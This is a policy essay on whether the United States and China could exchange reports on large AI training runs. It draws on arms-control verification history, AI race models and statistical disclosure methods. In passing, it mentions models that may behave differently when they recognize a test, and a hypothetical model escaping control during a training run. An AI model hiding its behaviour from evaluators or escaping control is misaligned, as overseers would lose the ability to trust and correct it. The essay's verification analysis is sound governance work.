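Inspections became acceptable when negotiators limited what they revealed. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any site at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 INF Treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. The Soviet Union made a banned missile and a permitted one at the same plant, so the Americans devised a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's design. Some proposals for AI try to limit what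 inspectors learn in a similar way, using yes-or-no proofs.

After the 1991 Gulf War, nobody found a way to inspect Iraq for banned weapons without exposing Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programs and protected him. His fear of spying was reasonable, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

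Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that refused to disclose where a training run took place could face the same suspicion, even if it was only protecting an intelligence agency that used the building.

### Three inspections or seven

In the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the trade-off became a dispute over how many inspections to allow. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit some of the doubtful sites. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

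Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The United States had suggested 20 inspections in 1960, according to a chronology in Time. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that the American negotiator William Foster thought six would be enough while official policy still called for ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also describes a misunderstanding. Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 that he accepted an American offer of two to four inspections, but Arthur Dean, the negotiator who had supposedly made the offer with no interpreter present, insisted that he had said eight to ten.

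Khrushchev saw more than three inspections as spying, and in July 1963 he withdrew his offer of even three. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that he compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a ban that needed no inspections. Underground testing continued for three more decades.

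Daley expects a similar dispute over AI. A government afraid of spying would limit what it reports. The other side would then be less sure that this government was complying, and opponents of the agreement in parliament or the security services would use the doubt to demand stronger proof. That proof would require more access, which would make the first government more afraid of spying.

If the reporting country deleted the site from the sample report, for instance, the monitor could no longer check the reported figure of 100,000 chips against satellite images. The country's critics might demand the data center's electronic logs instead, which would reveal far more than the address.

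A monitor with stronger AI tools could find a hidden run in less data, but it could also extract more secrets from the same data, so the reporting country might offer less. Any fixed threshold also weakens as developers become more efficient, which adds to the doubt. Daley's account is a forecast based on nuclear history.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Disclosing the location of a data center seems a modest concession by comparison.

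Baker also finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of a weaker one. Inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. A modest exchange of reports might similarly build the trust needed for a fuller one. But Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what is on them.

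### When knowing more calms a race

Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a government that can't see its rival's program may assume the worst. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. By 1965 the Americans had built more than 1,000. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented this arms race.

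Openness can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile gap with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead in space. President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry, but after the launch he gave the American satellite program priority, and it succeeded four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so they show only that both effects are possible.

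Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) examined the question in *Racing to the Precipice* with a simple model of a race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Cutting safety can add at most one point to a team's score, so it has less effect on who wins when μ is high.

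Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know neither capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
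| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about either team's capability, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help it. Governments know something about their own programs, so the last two columns are more relevant to training-run reports. Two countries that shared reports would move from knowing only their own capability partway toward knowing each other's as well.

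A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. Since the stronger team wins, the risk of disaster is high only if both are weak. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Sharing information therefore raises the risk in the second and fourth rows, where capability matters more. It lowers the risk in the third row, where cutting safety matters more and the teams are less hostile, so even a small lead lets the leader be careful.

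These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced it with a formula that allows for luck:

*leader's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))*

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

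In the model, a race with low decisiveness is safer if both sides know each other's capability. A country that learns it is far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety, and the leader can be careful too. In a highly decisive race between close and hostile rivals, shared knowledge is more dangerous, because each side sees that a small sacrifice of safety could win everything. In one simulation, the safer choice between sharing and secrecy changes when m is 6, but nobody knows the value of m for AI.

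In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a moderately hostile country that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when rivals are very hostile, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work. A report showing that China was far behind might therefore reassure Washington but not Beijing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to see a race as more decisive when progress is fast and predictable. If so, the recent acceleration at American developers may have made openness riskier than it was in 2023. But a training-run report would reveal only part of a country's capability, so its effect could be smaller than in the models.

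Both models also fix each side's capability at the start, so a country that learns about its rival can change only how careful it is. Real governments could respond to a report by buying more chips, which might make a calmingly wide capability gap dangerously narrow.

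## Whether the United States and China would refuse equal disclosure

If the United States and China exchanged reports like the sample, both would fill in the same four fields but reveal different things. The leading country would show how much computing it takes to lead, while the country behind would show what it lacks and how it works around the shortage.

Suppose the United States and China each report a training run on 100,000 chips. A Chinese ministry could treat the American figure as a target to match. An American official reading the Chinese form would ask where the chips came from, and might tighten export controls. If China reported only 20,000 chips, the official might conclude that the controls were working and should stay. Beijing could therefore expect either figure to be used to justify export controls.

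The two countries also differ in how much they still keep secret. Washington would learn more than Beijing from national totals, but less from reports on single runs. American forms would also be easier to believe, because Beijing could check them against company accounts, building permits and press reports.

### When both sides would sign

A simple model shows how much this imbalance matters. It has three quantities:

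- **a**: what the United States gains by reading Chinese reports
- **b**: what China gains by reading American reports
- **c**: what each side gains from the exchange itself, for instance through fewer false alarms

If each country loses exactly what the other learns, then:

*American net gain = a − b + c*

*Chinese net gain = b − a + c*

Both results are positive only if a and b differ by less than c. In this model, valuable secrets don't prevent a deal as long as the two sides' secrets are worth about the same.

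With invented values of 6 for a, 9 for b and 2 for c, the United States would lose 1 and China would gain 5, so Washington would refuse. The negotiators could delete a field that mostly helps China, such as the length of each run. If that cut b to 5, the United States would gain 3 and China 1. They could also add a field that mostly helps the United States, such as the chip type. If that raised a to 8, the United States would gain 1 and China 3, so a longer form can be easier to agree on than a shorter one.

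The model leaves out companies, which may suffer even when their government gains. It also assumes that both governments agree on the values. If each thinks its own secrets are worth 9 and the other's only 5, both expect to lose 2, and both refuse a balanced exchange. That seems a realistic danger, since each government knows its own secrets well and can only guess at the other's.

### What the United States refused in 2001

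The United States has turned down an exchange of sensitive declarations before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required countries to declare biological defense programs and sites such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, and to accept visits to some of them. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft.

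His argument had three premises:

1. The protocol would not catch cheats, because a weapons program can use the same equipment as a legitimate laboratory.
2. Declarations and visits would put national security and confidential business information at risk.
3. Redrafting could not solve these problems, because the traditional methods of arms control do not suit biology.

Six weeks later, the New York Times revealed several secret American biological defense projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. Declarations might have exposed work of this kind. War on the Rocks notes that the talks also failed for reasons other than the mixture of legal and illegal activity in the same buildings.

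The premise about secrets applies almost unchanged to training-run reports, since private companies carry out the runs, some possibly for intelligence agencies. The premise about cheating applies less well, because a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips and a power supply that satellites can help to estimate, whereas a germ laboratory could fit in an ordinary building.

The United States rejected a binding duty to disclose combined with foreign visits, but it did not refuse all exchange. It still files and publishes the voluntary yearly declarations that members of the convention agreed on in the 1980s, which cover high-security laboratories and defense programs. China files them too, though it has usually kept them from the public.

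The United States agreed to foreign inspections for chemical weapons when the industry was willing and American officials kept a veto. The main American chemical industry association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the treaty lets international inspectors into private plants, and the Senate approved it in 1997. In 1998 Congress allowed the President to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

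AI companies are divided between wanting to pace AI development and wanting to guard their data. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But supporting such tools does not mean a company would share its own training dates with Beijing, and Anthropic's redactions that autumn show that a company that favors pacing may still guard its data carefully.

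### What American officials have said in 2026

The Trump administration's main argument for secrecy would be that the American lead is worth protecting. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Training-run reports would weaken that defense if they helped Chinese developers catch up.

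Other officials have objected to control rather than to disclosure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). President Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither remark rules out an exchange of reports, which would not create a governing body or stop anyone from training a model.

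The administration's secrecy about its own tests is a stronger sign of reluctance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Security agencies use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models qualify. They keep the test secret partly because its thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do. A government that hides these thresholds would probably not want to give a rival the names and sites of its largest training runs.

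Washington could still gain from an exchange. Bessent told reporters that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Much of American chip policy depends on that belief, and Chinese reports that listed chip types and run sizes would help to test it. Advance notices could also make Washington less likely to spend heavily on responding to a Chinese program that did not exist.

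The value of these gains depends on what the United States can find out by other means. It can already use its chip licenses to require some customers of foreign data centers to identify themselves, so it has less reason to trade disclosures of its own for the same names. It would also have to start collecting reports from its own companies before it could share any, since no American rule now requires them.

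### The sceptical case

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the case against any such agreement for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue as follows:

1. China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if an agreement slows everyone else.
2. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies cheat.
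3. Inspectors could not detect the cheating, because the same model can do legal work in the morning and write phishing emails at noon.
4. The United States should therefore deny China chips, tools and cloud access by its own decisions and those of its allies.

To support the claim about cheating, they cite Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union, whose record of compliance they call extremely poor. They add that treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while violators kept learning.

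Much of this applies to limits on AI rather than to reports. An exchange of forms would not slow American training, so China could not use it for that purpose. American engineers would still learn from their own runs.

The argument about unequal honesty does apply. If the United States filed true reports and China filed false ones, only China would gain intelligence. Suppose a is 6, b is 5 and c is 2 in the model, so both sides would sign. If 60% of what Washington read was worthless, a would fall to 2.4 for the United States, and its gain of 3 would become a loss of 0.6. Washington would have to detect enough false reports, or at least discount them correctly, to make the exchange worthwhile.

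Dodge and Hochberg consider that impossible because computing time, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (According to a note in the article, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this claim, and the two then edited it.) The claim is too broad, because inspectors can count chips and often measure a data center's power use, even though they can't count talent. A false chip type can also be exposed if it implies a utilization that no real run achieves. Checking a run's purpose would be much harder, but the sample report doesn't state it.

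The sceptics expect Beijing to sign an agreement and then lie, but China's nuclear record, as usually read, suggests that Beijing might refuse to sign anything that required precise numbers.

### What China's record suggests

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Chinese officials have long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first because they have far more warheads, and that a state's intentions matter more than how many warheads it has. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first and regards that promise as a form of openness.

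The policy has a military logic. A country with a small arsenal can deter an attack only if some of its missiles would survive one, and an attacker that doesn't know how many there are, or where, can't be sure of destroying them all. A country with more weapons can reveal more with less risk. A country with fewer AI chips could reason the same way if it thought a rival might sabotage its data centers or cut off its suppliers.

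Secrecy has protected China less as satellites have improved. In 2021, American researchers using commercial images found about 300 missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. Beijing held rare arms control talks with Washington in November 2023 but suspended them the following July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in their first three-way talks, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting could "become a quickly forgotten photo op" or prove historic.

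China has accepted some intrusive rules. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical sites hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the 1996 negotiations on a full nuclear test ban, China agreed to inspections in principle but feared that countries with better satellites and more spies would use their own intelligence to demand inspections. It wanted two-thirds of the treaty's executive council to approve each one, but the final text requires only 30 of the council's 51 votes.

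China has also given warning of single events. Since 2009, China and Russia have had an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 China told the United States and some other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. Such notices prevent other countries from mistaking a launch for an attack, without disclosing how many missiles China has. A bare notice that a large training run was about to start would be similar, though a run lasts for months and gives a rival far more time to act.

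### Chinese secrecy law

Chinese companies could not decide for themselves to send reports abroad. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, restricts the transfer of state secrets to foreigners, and these secrets can include information about science, technology and economic development. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies.

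The government could still join an exchange under these laws, because it decides what is secret and can approve transfers, but the laws would make its reports harder to check. An engineer or journalist who showed foreigners that a report was false would risk prosecution. American law also punishes leaks of classified information, but most commercial training runs in the United States are not classified.

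Chinese developers have sometimes disclosed more than a regulator would ask for. DeepSeek did so for V3, but it had nothing to hide, since its chips had been legal to import. A developer that used smuggled chips, or rented chips in a country now under American pressure, would have good reason to withhold such details.

### Why Beijing might refuse or accept

China's strongest reason to refuse is that the United States might use the reports to tighten its chip controls. The Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Chinese official could reasonably assume that any overseas data center named in a report would be targeted next.

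Chinese commentators also distrust American motives. Before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They expected more American controls whatever the talks produced, and thought these would only speed up China's push for self-sufficiency. On that view, disclosure would not bring China any relief from the controls.

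Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that American institutions write the standards for dangerous models, and that these standards then help shield American firms and justify export controls. From Beijing, a system built on American companies' closed models looks inseparable from those companies' interests. The same objection would apply to training-run reports if Washington alone set their threshold and form.

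But Dong is open to China being checked. Dong accepts that safety promises do little to reassure Washington if no outsider can verify them, and rejects the common view that the two countries must build trust first. Cold War rivals used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because they did not trust each other. For AI, Dong proposes independent tests before release and tamper-evident records of which model someone ran, which tools it used and what it did, without exposing weights or trade secrets. Dong wants the checks to be continuous and jointly designed, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test.

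These proposals concern the behavior and use of finished models. Dong does not propose that China declare the size, dates or customers of its training runs, and a Chinese company might well call those trade secrets. The essay shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can publicly defend verification, but it does not show that Beijing would accept training-run reports.

The same is true of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. Its twelve authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. They argue that verification could give each country more confidence in the other and so let the two cooperate on more risks, and they look for lessons in past cooperation. They also discuss how to turn general goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and describe three ways to check them, based on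 oversight, proof and infrastructure.

A training-run report would fit best with oversight, though proof or monitoring equipment could support it. The paper says that some of these methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and companies. It describes possible arrangements without predicting that either government will adopt them.

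Equal disclosure would give Beijing compute figures for American runs. It might also weaken the argument for emergency measures against China, if credible reports showed that Chinese runs were smaller than Washington feared. Refusing all openness would also be awkward for Beijing, because Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that the technology should serve "shared prosperity and common security".

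### What the two governments have agreed

No publicly described agreement between the United States and China requires either country to report a training run. The table lists what these agreements have produced on AI so far.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What each side must tell the other |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
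| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for a government dialogue | Nothing specified |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Incidents, not yet defined |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Nothing announced |

The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because general diplomats ran them, without agencies that understood advanced models and had authority over them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, after the May 2026 summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the two presidents had agreed on a new dialogue.

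In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The Chinese statement mentioned both the dialogue and the channel but was only a page long and "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

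Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give. An ordinary training run is not an incident, but if a model escaped control during one, a warning through the channel might reveal that the run existed. The government could still report the accident without disclosing the number of chips.

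Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could show how each government checks models for dangers without revealing when the next model would be ready.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting are less consistent. The two presidents met for an hour on November 19, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warm gestures amid unsettled disputes over chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but doesn't describe them. The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without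 them. A training-run report would do little to check that promise, because it concerns how armies use AI.

### The case for a limited exchange

Proposals for cooperation range from very demanding to modest. At the demanding end, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early. Because the parties would not trust each other, verification is central to the plan, and it would require far more than a voluntary notice.

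The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "limited and strategic sharing" of emerging threats and of ways to detect dangerous abilities. Governments could discuss some of this directly and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial talks between experts. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) takes a middle position on the two presidents, adding in its headline that readers shouldn't "count them out either".

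Some Chinese institutions see openings too. An article on the website of Tsinghua University's center for international security (CISS) describes encouraging signs that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. A Fudan University analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean toward trade, with practical work on export controls and model governance, because the trade negotiators were coordinating it.

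The link with trade could help if Washington valued Chinese reports highly and Beijing feared giving them. The United States might then offer something other than its own reports, such as easier licenses for some chips. In the model, such a concession could make up for a gap between a and b larger than c. But Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that the administration was taking a "very firm line". Offering more H200s would also be worth little to Beijing if Chinese companies continue to order few of them.

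Both governments also lack an office that could run an exchange. Asia Society finds that American expertise in testing models is mainly in a Commerce Department center with no power to regulate, while the security agencies have authority but less testing experience. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society forecasts that one or two years of talks will produce several narrow measures, probably starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, rather than a single treaty.

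IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes filling the gap with a coordinating group that would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity experts. The group would copy the format of an existing forum in which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Its proposed task is to deal with risks and incidents, but a body like this might handle training notices later.

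### Which fields might come first

A government that refuses to give its rival a complete report may still agree to share part of one. The positions in the table are forecasts based on each country's record and on what each field would reveal. Neither government has stated them.

| Item | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a reportable run | Could accept early | Could accept early, if jointly written |
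| Notice that a run has started | Possible | Possible |
| Number of chips in a single run | Would resist | Would resist |
| Length of the run | Would resist if combined with the number of chips | Possible |
| Chip type | Could accept | Would resist strongly |
| Customer | Could accept for known commercial partners | Would resist |
| Site | Would resist during the run | Would resist strongly |

The two governments would most likely begin by agreeing on which runs count, because that discloses nothing about any particular run. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the consultant Paul Triolo predicted the talks would try to settle basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model. Even that could be difficult if it involved the classified American thresholds. A threshold based on the number of operations would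 avoid this problem, since the usual figure of 10^26 is already public.

A notice that a run has started is the next most plausible step. American developers already announce some of their plans, and China gives notice of some missile launches. The notice could name the country and the month but leave out the company, chips and site. Both governments would still have to exempt or disguise secret runs, so a missing notice would be weaker evidence that no run had started.

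The two countries would resist disclosing different fields. The United States would be hurt most by reporting the number of chips together with the length of a run, because Beijing could then work out the compute behind a named or easily identified American model. Washington could accept disclosing the chip type, since American developers' main suppliers are well known. China could more easily disclose how long its runs last than which chips it uses, where they are or who rents them, because those three fields could lead directly to new restrictions or the loss of a supplier.

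Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They are unlikely to exchange even bare training notices there, since their governments have not yet publicly defined the incidents they already agreed to report.

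## Reporting totals instead of single runs

The United States and China would both resist disclosing the number of chips in a single run, but they might agree to share a total for many runs. Each government could collect full reports from its own companies, add up the figures and send only the total abroad. A rival would have to infer any one developer's figures from that total, and how hard that is depends mainly on how many developers contributed.

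Totals would also favor the United States in an exchange, because they show national capacity but not single runs. In the simple model, if totals are worth 5 to the United States and 2 to China, and each side still gains 2 from the exchange itself, the United States would gain 5 and China would lose 1. China would therefore have reason to refuse.

### Totals, bands, counts and regional sums

The table shows how a government could summarize ten runs like the sample in one quarter.

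| Summary | Example | What it hides | What it still shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 3.1 × 10^27 operations | The size, customer and site of each run | Growth or decline in the country's large-scale training |
| Size band | Between 10^27 and 10^28 operations | The exact amount, and any change within the band | The rough scale, and when the country moves into a new band |
| Count | 10 runs above 10^26 operations | How far each run exceeded the threshold | How often developers carry out large runs |
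| Regional sums | 2.2 × 10^27 operations in the south, 0.9 × 10^27 in the north | Single runs, if each region has several large sites | Where training is growing |

Even a wide band can help a rival narrow an earlier estimate. Suppose a rival already thinks that the sample run used between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26 operations. If a report puts the run in a band from 3 × 10^26 to 10 × 10^26, the rival can rule out everything below 3 × 10^26, which shrinks its range by almost half.

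A count hides little in extreme cases. If it is zero, the rival learns that no reportable run took place. If only one developer can afford runs above 10^27 operations and the count above that level is two, the rival learns that this developer did both.

Regional sums have the same weakness where a region has only one large data center, because the sum is then that site's total. Competitors can also learn from these sums. Heim and Egan proposed six-monthly figures for each region and suggested that the information should flow only from companies to the government, partly to avoid antitrust problems.

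### Subtracting the smaller developers

Suppose three developers carried out all of a country's large runs last quarter. If one unit is the compute of the sample run, they used 6, 3 and 1 units, and their government reports a total of 10. A rival can estimate each of the smaller two within 20%, so it subtracts them:

*largest developer = 10 − (3 ± 0.6) − (1 ± 0.2) = 6 ± 0.8*

The rival now knows the largest developer's compute to within about 13%, which is more accurate than its estimates for the other two developers. This could happen even if the largest developer had kept all its own figures secret.

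Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish, for example, the total sales of an industry with a few dominant firms. A simple precaution is to require a minimum number of contributors to each total. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's statistics office, includes such a rule alongside tests of how much the largest contributors dominate. A minimum of three would allow the government in the example to publish its total, even though that total exposes the largest developer.

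The p-percent rule tests for this exposure directly. As the American Statistical Association explains, the second-largest contributor can subtract its own figure from the total to estimate the largest one's. In the example, it would calculate 10 − 3 = 7, which is only 1 unit too high. Under the rule, a total is unsafe to publish if:

*total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest*

The left side is the amount everyone else contributed, which makes the estimate wrong. Here that remainder is 1. If the agency sets p at 20, the remainder must be at least 20% of 6, or 1.2, so the total is unsafe.

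A fourth developer that used 0.2 units would bring the remainder up to 1.2, and the total would pass. But a foreign intelligence service could still subtract its estimates of the smaller developers. A stricter version, the pq rule, allows for an outsider that can already estimate every contributor within q percent. A total is then unsafe if:

*q% of the remainder < p% of the largest*

If p and q are both 20, the remainder must be at least as large as the largest contribution, so the developers outside the top two would together have to use 6 units instead of 1.

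A total for all American AI computing would be safer than the example. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading American developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips. If a rival knew the exact total, it could estimate OpenAI's share by subtracting the estimates for the other four, but the combined errors in those estimates would give it a wider range for OpenAI than it has now.

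Large training runs are more concentrated than computing in general, since only two or three of those developers might have a reportable run under way in a given quarter. A government could lower the reporting threshold to include more developers, but this would add little to the remainder. More than 90 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be needed to add one unit.

An agency can also withhold an unsafe figure. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting published statistics, concentrates on this method. Withholding one figure is often not enough. If a government published a national total of 10 and regional sums of 3 and 1, but withheld the third region's sum, anyone could work out that it was 6. The government would have to withhold a second region's sum as well, which would make the report less useful.

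### Adding random noise

A government could add a random error to a total instead of withholding it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much error is enough. Its privacy setting, ε, limits how much the published total can depend on any one contributor. Adding or removing that contributor's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7, and a lower ε gives more privacy.

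A common method draws the error from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most likely and positive and negative ones are equally so:

*scale of the noise = largest contribution ÷ ε*

*standard deviation = √2 × scale*

In the example, the largest contribution is 6 and ε is 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 8.5, while the true total is 10. The published figure would be wrong by more than 6 units 37% of the time and negative 9% of the time. This much noise protects the largest developer but makes the total useless.

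Strictly, officials should also base the amount of noise on a maximum contribution fixed in advance. If they used the largest developer's actual figure, the amount of noise could reveal that developer's size.

Adding noise works much better when there are many small contributors. If 1,000 firms used one unit each, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 on a total of 1,000. A census can therefore protect individuals with noise that hardly affects its national figures, but enough noise to protect each of three AI developers would noticeably distort their total.

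A government could settle for less protection, since everyone already knows that the leading developers train large models. It might hide only differences of up to 20% in the largest developer's compute, or 1.2 units. At the same privacy setting, the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 1.7. A rival could then probably notice if the total doubled, but would often miss a 20% rise.

### Differences between quarters

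Repeated totals reveal more than a single one. Suppose the exact totals for four quarters are 10, 10, 14 and 10 units, and press reports suggest that only the largest developer started an extra run in the third quarter. If the rival knows that the other two developers' compute stayed the same, it can infer that the extra run used 4 units, or about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, even without knowing how much the other two used. A new developer's first large run could also show up as a jump in the total.

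Repeated reporting also makes random noise less effective. If the true total stayed at 10 and the government added fresh noise every quarter, a rival could average the published figures. After 16 quarters, the average would have a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 8.5 for a single figure.

The privacy settings of successive reports add up, so four quarterly reports at a setting of 1 give a setting of 4 for the year. A developer's data could then change the likelihood of the results by a factor of up to about 55, instead of 2.7. To keep the whole year at 1, officials would have to use a setting of 0.25 each quarter, which would raise the standard deviation to 34.

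Daley recommends that the body running an agreement should test how much its reports would leak to someone who queries them repeatedly or combines them with other data. He also recommends limiting how long the body keeps the information. Such rules could bind the body's staff, but a rival government could keep every total it received.

### The civil plutonium declarations

Governments have already tried exchanging national totals for plutonium, which can fuel both reactors and nuclear weapons. In 1997, Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, published them the next year as INFCIRC/549.

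According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004), the talks began because countries worried about growing civil stocks and the material expected from dismantled weapons. The nine states agreed on the rules among themselves, and the IAEA only provided a place to meet and published the results.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998) includes a form for reporting national plutonium totals as of December 31 each year. States report plutonium separated from used reactor fuel in four categories, including stocks at reprocessing plants, where the separation is done, and plutonium in fresh fuel. They round each figure to the nearest 100 kilograms and may write "less than 50 kg" for small amounts. They also estimate the plutonium still in used fuel, to the nearest 1,000 kilograms. The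 form doesn't require plant names.

These totals show that declared plutonium stocks have grown. Excluding American plutonium, most of which is probably in weapon components, they rose from about 161 tonnes in 1996 to 256 tonnes in 2008. On the same basis, the figures in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) add up to about 330 tonnes at the end of 2024.

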